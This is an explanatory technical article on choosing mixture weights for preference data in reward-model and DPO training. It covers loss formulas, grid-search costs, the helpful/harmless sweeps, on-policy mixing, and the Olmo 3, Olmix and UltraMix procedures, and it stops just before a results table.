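# Automated search for the mixture weights of preference data

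## Reward models, preference sources and mixture weights

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. The higher the score, the more likely people are to prefer that response to another. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, rank candidate answers and filter data. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, which often come from several datasets, such as votes by users of a public chat site, safety judgments by annotators, math and code answers that a program can check, and labels from other language models. Each dataset, or each domain within one, is a source. Mixture weights are nonnegative numbers that sum to one and set each source's share of the training. Engineers have mostly picked these weights by hand. In an automated search, an algorithm picks them by trying out or adjusting weights and measuring the resulting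 model.

### Preference pairs and the two losses

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses and a label that marks one of them, $y^+$, as preferred and the other, $y^-$, as rejected. The usual account of such labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Maximum likelihood then gives the Bradley–Terry loss for one pair:

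$$\ell_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as guessing. The loss falls to 0.127 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.127 if it scores it 2 points lower. A model that confidently disagrees with a label therefore incurs a high loss, even when the label is wrong.

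Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that developers usually maximize with reinforcement learning: the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between the model $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model under this objective has a closed form, $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

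$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that nobody can compute cheaply. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of the other. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y^+) - d_\theta(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad d_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

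Here $d_\theta(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely response $y$ is under the trained model than under the reference model.

DPO is Bradley–Terry training with a particular formula for the score, so a weighting method that needs only a loss per pair can run on DPO or on an ordinary reward model. The same weights may not suit both, though. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of model, trained on the same data from the same starting points. The DPO models were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but about as accurate or better when the test moved to math and code. Weights tuned with one loss should probably be checked again with the other.

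### The search problem

Let there be $k$ sources $D_1,\dots,D_k$, with $n_i$ pairs in source $i$. A mixture is a vector $w=(w_1,\dots,w_k)$ on the simplex $\Delta$, the set of all nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to one. A training run turns $w$ into a model $\theta(w)$ by minimizing, approximately, the weighted loss

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{z \in D_i} \ell(z;\theta)$$

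and a criterion $J$ grades the model, with lower values better. The search problem is to find

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \Delta} J(\theta(w)).$$

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as bilevel optimization, in which an outer problem over weights contains an inner problem over model parameters. The map $\theta(\cdot)$ contains everything about the run apart from the weights, including the architecture, the optimizer and the hyperparameters (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*). The best mixture is therefore specific to one run, and the formula does not guarantee that it stays best when the model grows.

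The search takes a lot of compute because each evaluation of $J$ requires a training run. In steps of ten percentage points, three sources give 66 mixtures to try and ten sources give 92,378. One pass over 10,000 pairs took about two GPU hours in the setup of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in preference training. At that rate, 66 runs, each making one pass over 115,000 pairs, would take about 1,500 GPU hours, and the 92,378 runs for ten sources would take about two million.

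### What a weight acts on

Training can weight a source by changing how often it draws pairs from that source (sampling weights) or by multiplying the loss of each pair (loss weights). Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two are equivalent when every gradient step uses all the data. Real training uses small random batches, which make gradients noisier with loss weights than with sampling weights. In their translation experiments, sampling converged faster but was more prone to overfitting the small source when they oversampled it heavily. Given enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

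Weighting the loss and changing the sampling can also give different results in preference training. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm that raises the weight of lagging sources during DPO. One version adjusts the loss and another adjusts the sampling. They ran both on 10,000 safety pairs plus ten copies of a 250-pair coding set, treating each copy as its own source. The loss version drew equally from all eleven sources, so in one epoch it saw only about 1,136 safety pairs, however high their weight, and it peaked at 90% non-toxic output. The sampling version soon drew more safety pairs and got close to 100%. They designed this lopsided case to bring out the difference, and in their other experiments the loss version often did as well or better.

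Weights can also be set for single pairs instead of whole sources. Source weights are the special case of these example weights in which all pairs of a source share one value, $w_i/n_i$. Example weights can reduce the influence of bad labels inside a good source, but the search then covers as many numbers as there are pairs. Weights of either kind can be static, meaning fixed for the whole run, or dynamic, meaning that they change during the run, as in AutoMixAlign. The formula for $w^*$ describes the static case; with dynamic weights, the search is for a whole schedule.

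The word "uniform" is easy to misread in this literature because papers use it differently. Uniform weighting in Corrado and colleagues' paper multiplies every pair's loss by one, so large sources dominate, while uniform sampling in the survey by Chen and colleagues gives every source the same share.

### A worked example

Pooling three sources of 100,000, 10,000 and 5,000 pairs gives them shares of 87%, 8.7% and 4.3%. An engineer who considers the small sources too valuable for such low shares might set equal shares instead, but keep the run at 115,000 draws. The number of passes over a source is its weight times the number of draws, divided by its size. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki et al., 2026) uses this formula for pretraining data.

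| Source size | Pooled share | Passes when pooled | Equal share | Passes with equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 87% | 1 | 33.3% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 1 | 33.3% | 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 4.3% | 1 | 33.3% | 7.7 |

The run goes through the smallest source about 7.7 times and sees at most 60% of the largest. With loss weights, the same figures become multipliers on the loss. The run makes one pass over the pool, and each pair from the smallest source counts 7.7 times. This makes training noisier, because the smallest source must supply a third of the total loss, but a random batch of 64 pairs contains fewer than three of its pairs on average, and about 6% of batches contain none.

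The evidence is mixed on whether 7.7 passes are too many for a reward model. The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that training for several epochs (passes over the whole training set) quickly overfit the model, so its developers used one. *Command A* (2025), on a model from the company Cohere, reports that performance collapsed on a second epoch. In *A Long Way to Go*, however, accuracy on held-out pairs had not dropped significantly after five epochs. The results may conflict partly because the measures differ. The InstructGPT developers saw overfitting in the validation loss, which can rise when a model grows overconfident, even if it still ranks most pairs correctly. All three cases also involve repeating an entire training set, whereas in the example two out of three draws come from other sources.

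The evidence from pretraining is more systematic. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the best number of repetitions rose with the length of training, fell with the size of the scarce source, and was higher for smaller models. If reward models behave the same way, the right weight for a small source depends on the size of the model and the length of the run. At a tenth of the draws, equal shares mean only 0.77 passes over the smallest source, so a short trial run would not show the harm from repetition.

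### Three criteria, three answers

We have not yet specified $J$. Three natural choices are the average loss over sources, the highest loss on any single source, and the loss on a target set, which is a small trusted dataset that represents what the developer wants. A toy case shows how much these choices can differ.

Suppose every pair contains a long answer and a short one, and the reward model can learn only a fixed bonus for length. Annotators in source 1 prefer the long answer 90% of the time, those in source 2 40% of the time, and those behind the target set 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry training converges when the model's probability for the long answer, $q$, equals the share of pairs in the mixture where annotators preferred the long answer: $q = 0.9w + 0.4(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight on source 1. The value of $q$ determines the model's loss on each source and on the target set.

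| Weight on source 1 | $q$ | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Average | Worst | Target set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.493 | 0.802 | 0.647 | 0.802 | 0.555 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.362 | 1.055 | 0.708 | 1.055 | 0.500 |

The average loss is lowest at a weight of 0.5, the worst-source loss at 0.2 and the target loss at 0.8. These are the exact optima, not just the best of the three rows. The worst-source optimum gives a poor model, which guesses at random on every pair. Source 2's labels are nearly random, so its loss is high whatever the model does, and minimizing the worst-source loss keeps shifting weight toward it.

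Using excess loss fixes much of this. Excess loss is the loss on a source minus the loss that a reference model reaches on the same source, so only the avoidable part counts. With a reference model fitted to each source separately, the best weight in the toy case moves from 0.2 to about 0.53. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) minimizes the worst excess loss over sources of pretraining text, and AutoMixAlign applies a similar rule to preference data. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) instead minimizes an average over evaluation tasks. Driss and colleagues use a target set.

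The toy model exaggerates the conflict because it has only one parameter. A real reward model can often infer from the prompt which kind of judgment applies, and Corrado and colleagues argue that language models are typically expressive enough to match a specialist on every source at once. The more this holds, the less the criteria conflict. Where sources disagree about similar prompts, choosing a criterion means choosing whose preferences take priority, which a search algorithm cannot decide.

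### From pretraining to preference data

Searching for mixtures on small models began in pretraining, where full-size trials are impractical. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind's researchers fixed the shares of Wikipedia and GitHub for the language model Gopher and tried seven combinations of the other sources by hand. Google's developers set the weights for *GLaM* (2021) based on how each component performed in a smaller model, while making sure small sources were not over-sampled. DoReMi turned the idea into an algorithm in 2023. It used a proxy model of 280 million parameters to find the weights for a model of 8 billion, and the search took 8% of the compute needed to train the larger model. RegMix and the data mixing laws followed, which train many small models on different mixtures and fit a regression or a curve to the results. Most of these methods assume rank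 invariance, meaning that mixtures keep the same ranking as models grow.

This recipe is harder to apply to preference data than to pretraining text, partly because preference datasets are small. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list five common ones, ranging from HelpSteer with 28,264 samples to SHP with 355,456. GLaM, by comparison, had 1.6 trillion tokens of text. With preference data, a limit on repetition therefore matters from the start. Some pretraining sources are scarce too, but Chen and colleagues found in *Olmix* that none of the six earlier search methods they compared set such a limit.

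The labels are also noisy, some datasets' far more than others'. With an automatic error detector, Pan and colleagues estimated that 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are suspect, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. These figures are rough, because such a detector is likely to flag hard or subjective pairs along with plain errors. People do disagree about these judgments. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a pipeline for generating preference data, human annotators agreed with one another on just under 80% of a sample. If the estimates are right and the errors are random flips, the lowest loss any model could reach is about 0.692 on SHP, barely better than guessing, and roughly 0.08 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A search that adds weight wherever the raw loss is highest would therefore favor SHP heavily and gain almost nothing, much as in the toy case.

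Finally, reward model training starts from a pretrained model, usually a language model with one added linear layer that outputs the score. In pretraining, the proxy and the full-size model both start from random parameters and learn nearly everything from the mixture. In reward modeling, they start from two different pretrained models, and the larger one probably handles most of the subjects in the sources better. A proxy with almost no ability to interpret code may gain little from coding pairs at any weight, while the full-size model might need only a few hundred of them.

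## Sweeping the ratio of helpful to harmless data across model sizes

A mixture of two sources has one free number, the share of the first source, so a handful of training runs can cover its range. The earliest detailed sweep of this kind seems to be in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to language models and compared two replies at each step. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful reply, which training treats as the rejected one.

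### Eleven mixtures

The researchers trained reward models, which they called preference models, at several sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the data from 100% helpfulness to 100% harmlessness in steps of 10%. They had 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, so they used 42,000 comparisons in every mixture. This kept the effect of the ratio separate from the effect of having more data. They measured accuracy on each kind of data, as the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score.

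Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other. The paper plots the accuracies without printing figures for the ends or the middle of the sweep, but it calls the results at the ends "significantly worse than chance". A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half the pairs right, so these models must have learned something systematically wrong for the other source. Helpfulness data favors the reply that gives users what they ask for, but if a user wants to plan a bank robbery, the harmlessness data marks that reply as the worse one. The toy model from the previous section has the same problem if it trains only on source 1, because it always prefers the long answer, which is wrong for most pairs in source 2.

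Bai and colleagues think their data collection method made the conflict worse. Their harmlessness data mostly taught models to avoid harmful requests and rarely showed a constructive way to handle one.

The second finding is that the effect of the mixture depends on model size. Bai and colleagues averaged the two accuracies and plotted the average against the mixture. For large models, the curve is steep near 0% and 100% and flat in between. For small models, it slopes more gradually and has a more distinct peak in the middle. The researchers suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score it accordingly, and that larger models are better at the first step. Consistent with this explanation, a separate experiment in the paper found that the internal activations of larger models separated harmful requests from ordinary ones more cleanly.

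### What the shape of the curve means for a search

Steep edges mean that leaving out a source is costly. A flat middle means that fine-tuning the ratio gains little. Some of this shape follows from diminishing returns alone. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose accuracy on each source rises by $g$ points whenever its number of pairs doubles, and that the sources neither help nor hurt each other. With a fixed total, a mixture that gives one source share $w$ then falls short of the equal split, in mean accuracy, by

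$$\frac{g}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{4w(1-w)}$$

points. If $g$ is 2, a 30/70 mixture loses about 0.25 points, a 10/90 mixture 1.5 points and a 1/99 mixture 4.7 points. Conflict between the sources makes the edges steeper still.

Differences of a quarter of a point are also hard to measure. On a test set of 2,300 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost one point. Scoring two mixtures on the same pairs reduces the noise in the comparison, but a search could still use most of its runs to compare mixtures whose scores are too close to distinguish. A better search would give every useful source some weight and then stop early.

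The best ratio is easier to find on a small proxy model, because its curve has a clearer peak. If the full-size model's curve is nearly flat across the middle of the range, a slightly wrong ratio does that model little harm, but the right one also brings little benefit.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Bai and colleagues also left the data alone and changed the loss. They had more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, so they multiplied the harmlessness loss by a factor $\lambda$:

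$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda L_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \lambda \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 10\}$$

Mean accuracy was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at the default of 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 again affected small models more, lowering accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model.

These values of $\lambda$ cover less of the range of mixtures than they seem to. If helpfulness pairs outnumber harmlessness pairs two to one, for example, $\lambda = 1$ gives harmlessness a third of the total weight, $\lambda = 2$ gives it half and $\lambda = 10$ gives it 83%. None of these shares is close to 0% or 100%, where the first experiment found the large losses.

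Helpfulness and harmlessness may also be unusually hard to combine. When the researchers added comparisons of text summaries to both, large reward models did as well on each part of the data as models trained on that part alone. The ratio probably matters even less for sources like these, which train different skills and do not contradict each other.

### Five sources at four model sizes

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested a single mixture of five sources on models of different sizes. The sources were Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, OASST1 (conversations with an open-source assistant), WebGPT (answers written with the help of web search) and a set of text summaries. The researchers mixed the sources equally, drawing about 40,000 pairs from each and repeating pairs where a source had too few. They compared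 a reward model trained on all five with specialists, each trained and tested on one source. The table gives the mixed model's accuracy minus the specialist's, in percentage points.

| Test source | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | −2.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Harmless | −4.5 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| OASST1 | −2.3 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
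| WebGPT | +0.3 | −0.5 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Summaries | −5.1 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Mean | −2.9 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

The means here are calculated from the five rows. The paper's own averages do not all match its per-source figures, but they also show mixing hurting the 1.4-billion-parameter model and helping the 7-billion one. Those averages are 62.4% with mixing and 65.5% for specialists at 1.4 billion parameters, and 70.1% and 69.3% at 7 billion.

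Unlike in Anthropic's sweep, adding a source did not take pairs away from the others. The small model's losses therefore probably come from interference between sources, not from a shortage of data. The loss on harmlessness shrinks steadily with model size, from 4.5 points to 0.9.

The overall trend is less certain. The gain at 7B depends on WebGPT, which has the smallest test set (901 pairs). If WebGPT is excluded, mixing loses 3.7 points at 1.4B, 1.6 at 2.8B, 0.4 at 7B and 1.1 at 13B. The two smaller models also belong to a different family from the two larger ones, so differences in pretraining could explain part of the improvement between 2.8B and 7B.

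Mixed training also worsened the 13B model's calibration, which accuracy does not measure. Zeng and colleagues found a calibration error (the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) of 0.056 with mixed training and 0.028 for the specialists, although accuracy was about the same. The Bradley–Terry loss penalizes misplaced confidence, so a search that minimizes loss on the target set could select a different mixture from one that maximizes accuracy.

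The paper also proposes a remedy, MORE, which recomputes the source weights for every batch. It chooses weights to make the combined gradient of the five losses as small as possible, using only the last layer's gradient to save compute. This is meant to keep the model from learning the quirks of any one source. Calibration improved at all four sizes. Mean accuracy rose by 0.7 points at 1.4B, barely changed at 2.8B, rose by 0.2 at 7B and fell by 0.6 at 13B, roughly as expected if larger models are less sensitive to the weights.

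The models in both studies are old. Anthropic's date from 2022 or earlier, and Pythia and Llama 2 date from 2023. Newer models of the same size are much more capable, so mixing may stop hurting at a smaller size today, and the table should not be used to estimate that size.

The more recent *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) tested a much narrower range. It trained 7B and 8B language models with ratios of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data of 1:5, 1:10 and 1:20. The best average score usually came from 1:10, a share of about 9%. This fits the idea that a small share of a source can have a large effect, but the paper tested no ratio above 1:5, so it doesn't show whether an equal split would have done better.

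### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Recent sweeps have also looked at where the responses come from. In on-policy pairs, both responses were written by the model about to be trained, while those in off-policy pairs came from other models or people. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two language models with 8 billion parameters using DPO, varying the ratio of on-policy to off-policy pairs while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled several responses per prompt, scored them with a strong reward model, and took the best as preferred and the worst as rejected.

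An equal split of on-policy and off-policy pairs did best on both models. Li and Khashabi report exact results for the equal split and the two extremes, but only plot the other ratios. The scores below are length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Starting model | Preference data | All off-policy | Half and half | All on-policy |
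| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 29.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 25.1 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 6.03 points over training on one kind of data, but this matches the average for the two Tulu rows alone. The average across all four rows is 4.5 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so Llama's 1.5-point lead on UltraFeedback could be due to chance, while the Tulu gains are too large for that explanation.

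On-policy and off-policy data seem to complement each other. With Llama, on-policy training beat off-policy training by 5.7 points on math prompts and 7.0 on coding, but trailed by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations. Neither kind alone made the model worse than its starting point on AlpacaEval, so using only one kind is less risky here than in Anthropic's sweep. Li and Khashabi also found that data quality matters as well as the ratio. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback and mixing it with an equal amount of on-policy data improved the results further.

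The best ratio may not carry over to other setups. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) also trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts, with on-policy shares of 0%, 10% and 20%. With high-quality preferred responses, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 at 0% to 39.4 at 10%, then fell slightly to 39.2 at 20%. With low-quality ones, it rose from 25.8 to 27.7, then fell to 27.4. The gain came with the first 10%, much as the curves for Anthropic's large models are steep near the edges. The researchers did not go above 20% because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable, so their results do not test an equal split.

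The quality of the preferred responses changed scores by 9 to 12 points in these runs, more than any change in the ratio did. The results also depend on the benchmark. With the high-quality responses, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell from 58.6% to 56.4% as the on-policy share rose to 20%. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* likewise reports systematic differences in how well on-policy and static data work, and on-policy data is not always better. An equal split is a sensible first guess, but it probably won't be best in every case.

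### From one ratio to many

All the sweeps above vary a single ratio. The grid grows quickly with more sources, because there are $\binom{10+k-1}{k-1}$ ways to divide the mixture among $k$ sources in steps of one tenth. Only $\binom{9}{k-1}$ of these include every source.

| Sources | Mixtures in 10% steps | Mixtures that use every source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
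| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

The last column shows the more serious problem. If leaving out a source does the most harm, a grid for ten sources should mostly contain mixtures that include all ten, but with 10% steps only the equal split does. Steps of 5% give 92,378 mixtures that use every source, out of about 10 million. If the step stays fixed, the number of mixtures grows only polynomially with the number of sources. But the average share shrinks as sources are added, so the step has to shrink too. If the step equals the average share, $1/k$ for $k$ sources, each additional source roughly quadruples the grid, which is exponential growth.

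Tuning one ratio at a time while holding the others fixed takes fewer runs. Ten sources have nine free ratios, so trying eleven settings for each would take 99 runs. This approach assumes that the ratios do not interact, for example that the best balance of helpful and harmless data stays the same after someone doubles the share of coding pairs. Developers who set larger mixtures by hand make much the same assumption when they add or remove one source at a time.

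## Choosing a preference mixture by hand: Olmo 3 and UltraMix

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how developers set a preference mixture by adding and removing sources. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The description covers Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, which is trained with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

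The sources in this mixture are sets of prompts, and the developers generated the responses themselves. For some pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For others, GPT-4.1 graded four responses from different models, and the best and worst became the pair. A source's weight therefore sets how often its kind of prompt appears, while what a model learns from a pair depends on how the two responses differ.

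### Twenty runs to set the shares

The developers began with a base mixture of 100,000 prompts, drawn almost uniformly from their pool, apparently by prompt rather than by source. The one exception was WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which they capped at 35%. They say in a footnote that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

They then trained seven models, each with one domain removed, and three more on 50,000 prompts from the base plus 50,000 from a single domain. They used these results and their own intuition to compose nine candidate mixtures, compared them with the base and chose the final one. Including the base, that makes 20 training runs before any sweep of the learning rate or the dataset size. AutoMixAlign avoids such ablations by adjusting the weights during training.

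The shares below are calculated from the published prompt counts. The other columns show the change in the nine-benchmark average from the base mixture's 54.3. The model scored 50.1 before DPO.

| Domain | Final share | Domain removed | Domain upsampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 16.1% | −4.0 | |
| Coding | 16.0% | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Science | 13.5% | −1.5 | |
| Chat | 11.8% | −1.2 | −1.3 |
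| Math | 10.4% | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Safety | 10.3% | −3.3 | |
| Miscellaneous, and prompts not used in fine-tuning | 18.1% | −6.0 | |
| Multi-turn conversations | 3.8% | | |

The miscellaneous share is approximate, because the final counts use slightly different categories from the removal experiment.

Removing math did not hurt performance, yet math still made up a tenth of the final mixture. Upsampling lowered the average in all three cases. Ettinger and colleagues report that their hand-made mixtures beat the base, but their results table leaves out the nine candidates, so the margin is unclear. Some of it may be luck, because if nine mixtures are equally good and each score has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the highest score will be about $1.5s$ too high on average.

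Much of the variation in the table comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. The score fell from 68.5 with the base mixture to 38.6 without the miscellaneous prompts, 51.0 without the safety prompts and 51.7 with extra coding prompts. In each of these runs, HumanEval accounts for more than half of the drop in the average. But the score on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, rose by about a point in the last two runs. A model that had become worse at coding would probably have scored lower on both tests, so the cause may be narrower, such as the format of its answers.

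### More data and matching prompts do not always help

The effect of adding more DPO data varied by benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the score was still rising at that point. The developers therefore tuned the ratios within a fixed budget and treated dataset size as a separate setting.

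This complicates a search because the best weights may depend on the dataset's size. The final dataset has 259,922 prompts, but the mixtures in the experiments had 100,000, and the ratios that worked best at that size may not be best for the larger dataset. It also rules out the common shortcut of adding a new source to the existing data and checking whether the score goes up, because a drop could mean either that the source is bad or that the total is now too large.

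Adding prompts from a domain also did not reliably improve scores on the matching evaluation. Extra coding prompts lowered the HumanEval score by 16.8 points. Extra math prompts lowered the MATH score from 67.3 to 66.4, and extra chat prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score from 45.4 to 44.7. The math and chat changes are small enough to be noise. These runs also halved the base portion of the mixture, including the safety and instruction-following prompts that the removal runs had shown to matter, which may account for some of the harm.

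According to the paper, a prompt's subject does not determine the contrast between its two responses. A coding prompt, for example, may produce a pair that differs mainly in length or layout. Other experiments in the paper support the emphasis on contrast. With the reasoning version of Olmo 3, fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on those responses paired with much weaker ones raised it to 72.9. For Olmo 3 Instruct, making the GPT-graded pairs more contrasting raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4, and adding the pairs from Qwen's large and small models raised it to 60.4. No change to the prompt mixture in the table raised the average nearly as much.

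A mismatch between prompts and evaluations is more of a problem for people choosing by intuition than for an algorithm, which can measure the effect of every source on every benchmark. A harder problem for an algorithm is that the developers did not choose by benchmark alone. They also tried out the models informally, and they limited the difference in length between the two responses in chat pairs to 100 tokens. The limit lowered some scores after DPO but gave a better model after reinforcement learning. A search that used only the scores after DPO would have rejected the limit, and one that ran reinforcement learning for every candidate would take far more compute.

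### Olmix, the institute's search for pretraining mixtures

For pretraining, the same institute did automate the search. The method that Chen and colleagues present in *Olmix* follows the pattern of RegMix, but fits a separate formula for the loss on each evaluation task. It then solves

$$\min_{w \in \Delta} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(c_i + e^{a_i^\top w}\right) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(w \,\|\, w_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j \le \frac{rN_j}{R}$$

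where $T$ is the number of tasks, $c_i$ and $a_i$ are fitted constants, and $w_0$ gives each source a share proportional to its size. The constraint keeps a source of $N_j$ tokens from being repeated more than $r$ times in a run of $R$ tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested the design choices one by one, mostly on 24 topics of web text, with a full-size model of one billion parameters. Proxies with one million parameters ranked mixtures only roughly as the full-size model did (a rank correlation of 0.73), but from 15 million parameters the correlation was about 0.9. This supports rank invariance for pretraining, at least up to one billion parameters. The number of proxy runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources, and three runs per source plus three more were enough. By that rule, the eight domains in the table above would take 27 runs, not many more than the 20 the developers made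 by hand, and the 23 prompt sets behind them would take 72. In pretraining, the big saving in compute comes from the small size of the proxies, which have only 30 million parameters.

The limit on repetition worked best when it applied only to the final optimization and not to the trial mixtures. In that optimization, adding a moderate penalty for straying from the natural shares gave a better model than simply minimizing predicted loss, presumably because an exact optimizer tends to pick mixtures whose loss the fitted formula underestimates.

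The method did set most of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. Chen and colleagues say they used it throughout the model's development. Ettinger and colleagues cite it for their procedure but describe a version that differs in some details, such as using five proxy runs per source. The developers set the split between web text and code at 75 to 25 by hand and let the search choose only the programming languages within the code. For midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data after pretraining, they went back to testing sources individually and then trying whole mixtures.

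Olmix also avoids repeating the full search whenever the data changes. It freezes the ratios among the unchanged sources, treats them as one combined source and searches only over the rest. Suppose three sources have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the new search gives the old group 0.4 and an added source 0.6. The final weights are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Over five updates, ending with 64 sources, this method took 216 proxy runs, 74% fewer than the 832 used to search from scratch each time. It improved on the natural shares by 11.6%, compared with 12.2% for the searches from scratch. However, 832 runs was a generous budget, since searching from scratch with roughly as few runs as the reuse method still gave a 10.8% improvement.

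Neither the reuse nor the formula would necessarily work for preference data. Reuse works best when old and new sources affect different tasks, but in Olmo 3's DPO experiments even removing safety prompts changed a coding score by 17.5 points. The formula, $c_i + e^{a_i^\top w}$, can only rise or only fall along a straight line in the space of weights. The mixtures with no coding prompts, the base amount and extra coding prompts lie on such a line, but their AlpacaEval scores were 40.6, 45.4 and 36.3. If the peak at the base amount is not just luck, a preference search would need a more flexible formula.

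### UltraMix and rules for single pairs

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead built a mixture, UltraMix, by applying rules to individual preference pairs. They drew on five public datasets: TuluDPO (a broad collection of 272,898 pairs), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, ORPO and Code-Preference-Pairs. Llama 3.3 70B labeled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both responses. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, the reward model agreed with the preference label on only 70–80% of pairs.

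The rules kept a pair if its prompt was of good or excellent quality and not very easy, and if the reward model agreed with the label. They then dropped the quarter of each dataset with the lowest-scoring preferred responses (80% for the coding dataset) and removed duplicate prompts. A Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs barely beat one trained on TuluDPO, and did worse on coding and instruction following. So the researchers added about 17,000 math and coding pairs and then 3,000 pairs for information seeking and reasoning, some with prompts of only average quality.

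The final UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. TuluDPO supplies 81% of them, Code-Preference-Pairs 7%, ORPO 5%, UltraFeedback 4% and HelpSteer2 2%. These shares follow from the rules for pairs, and nobody tuned them directly. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks.

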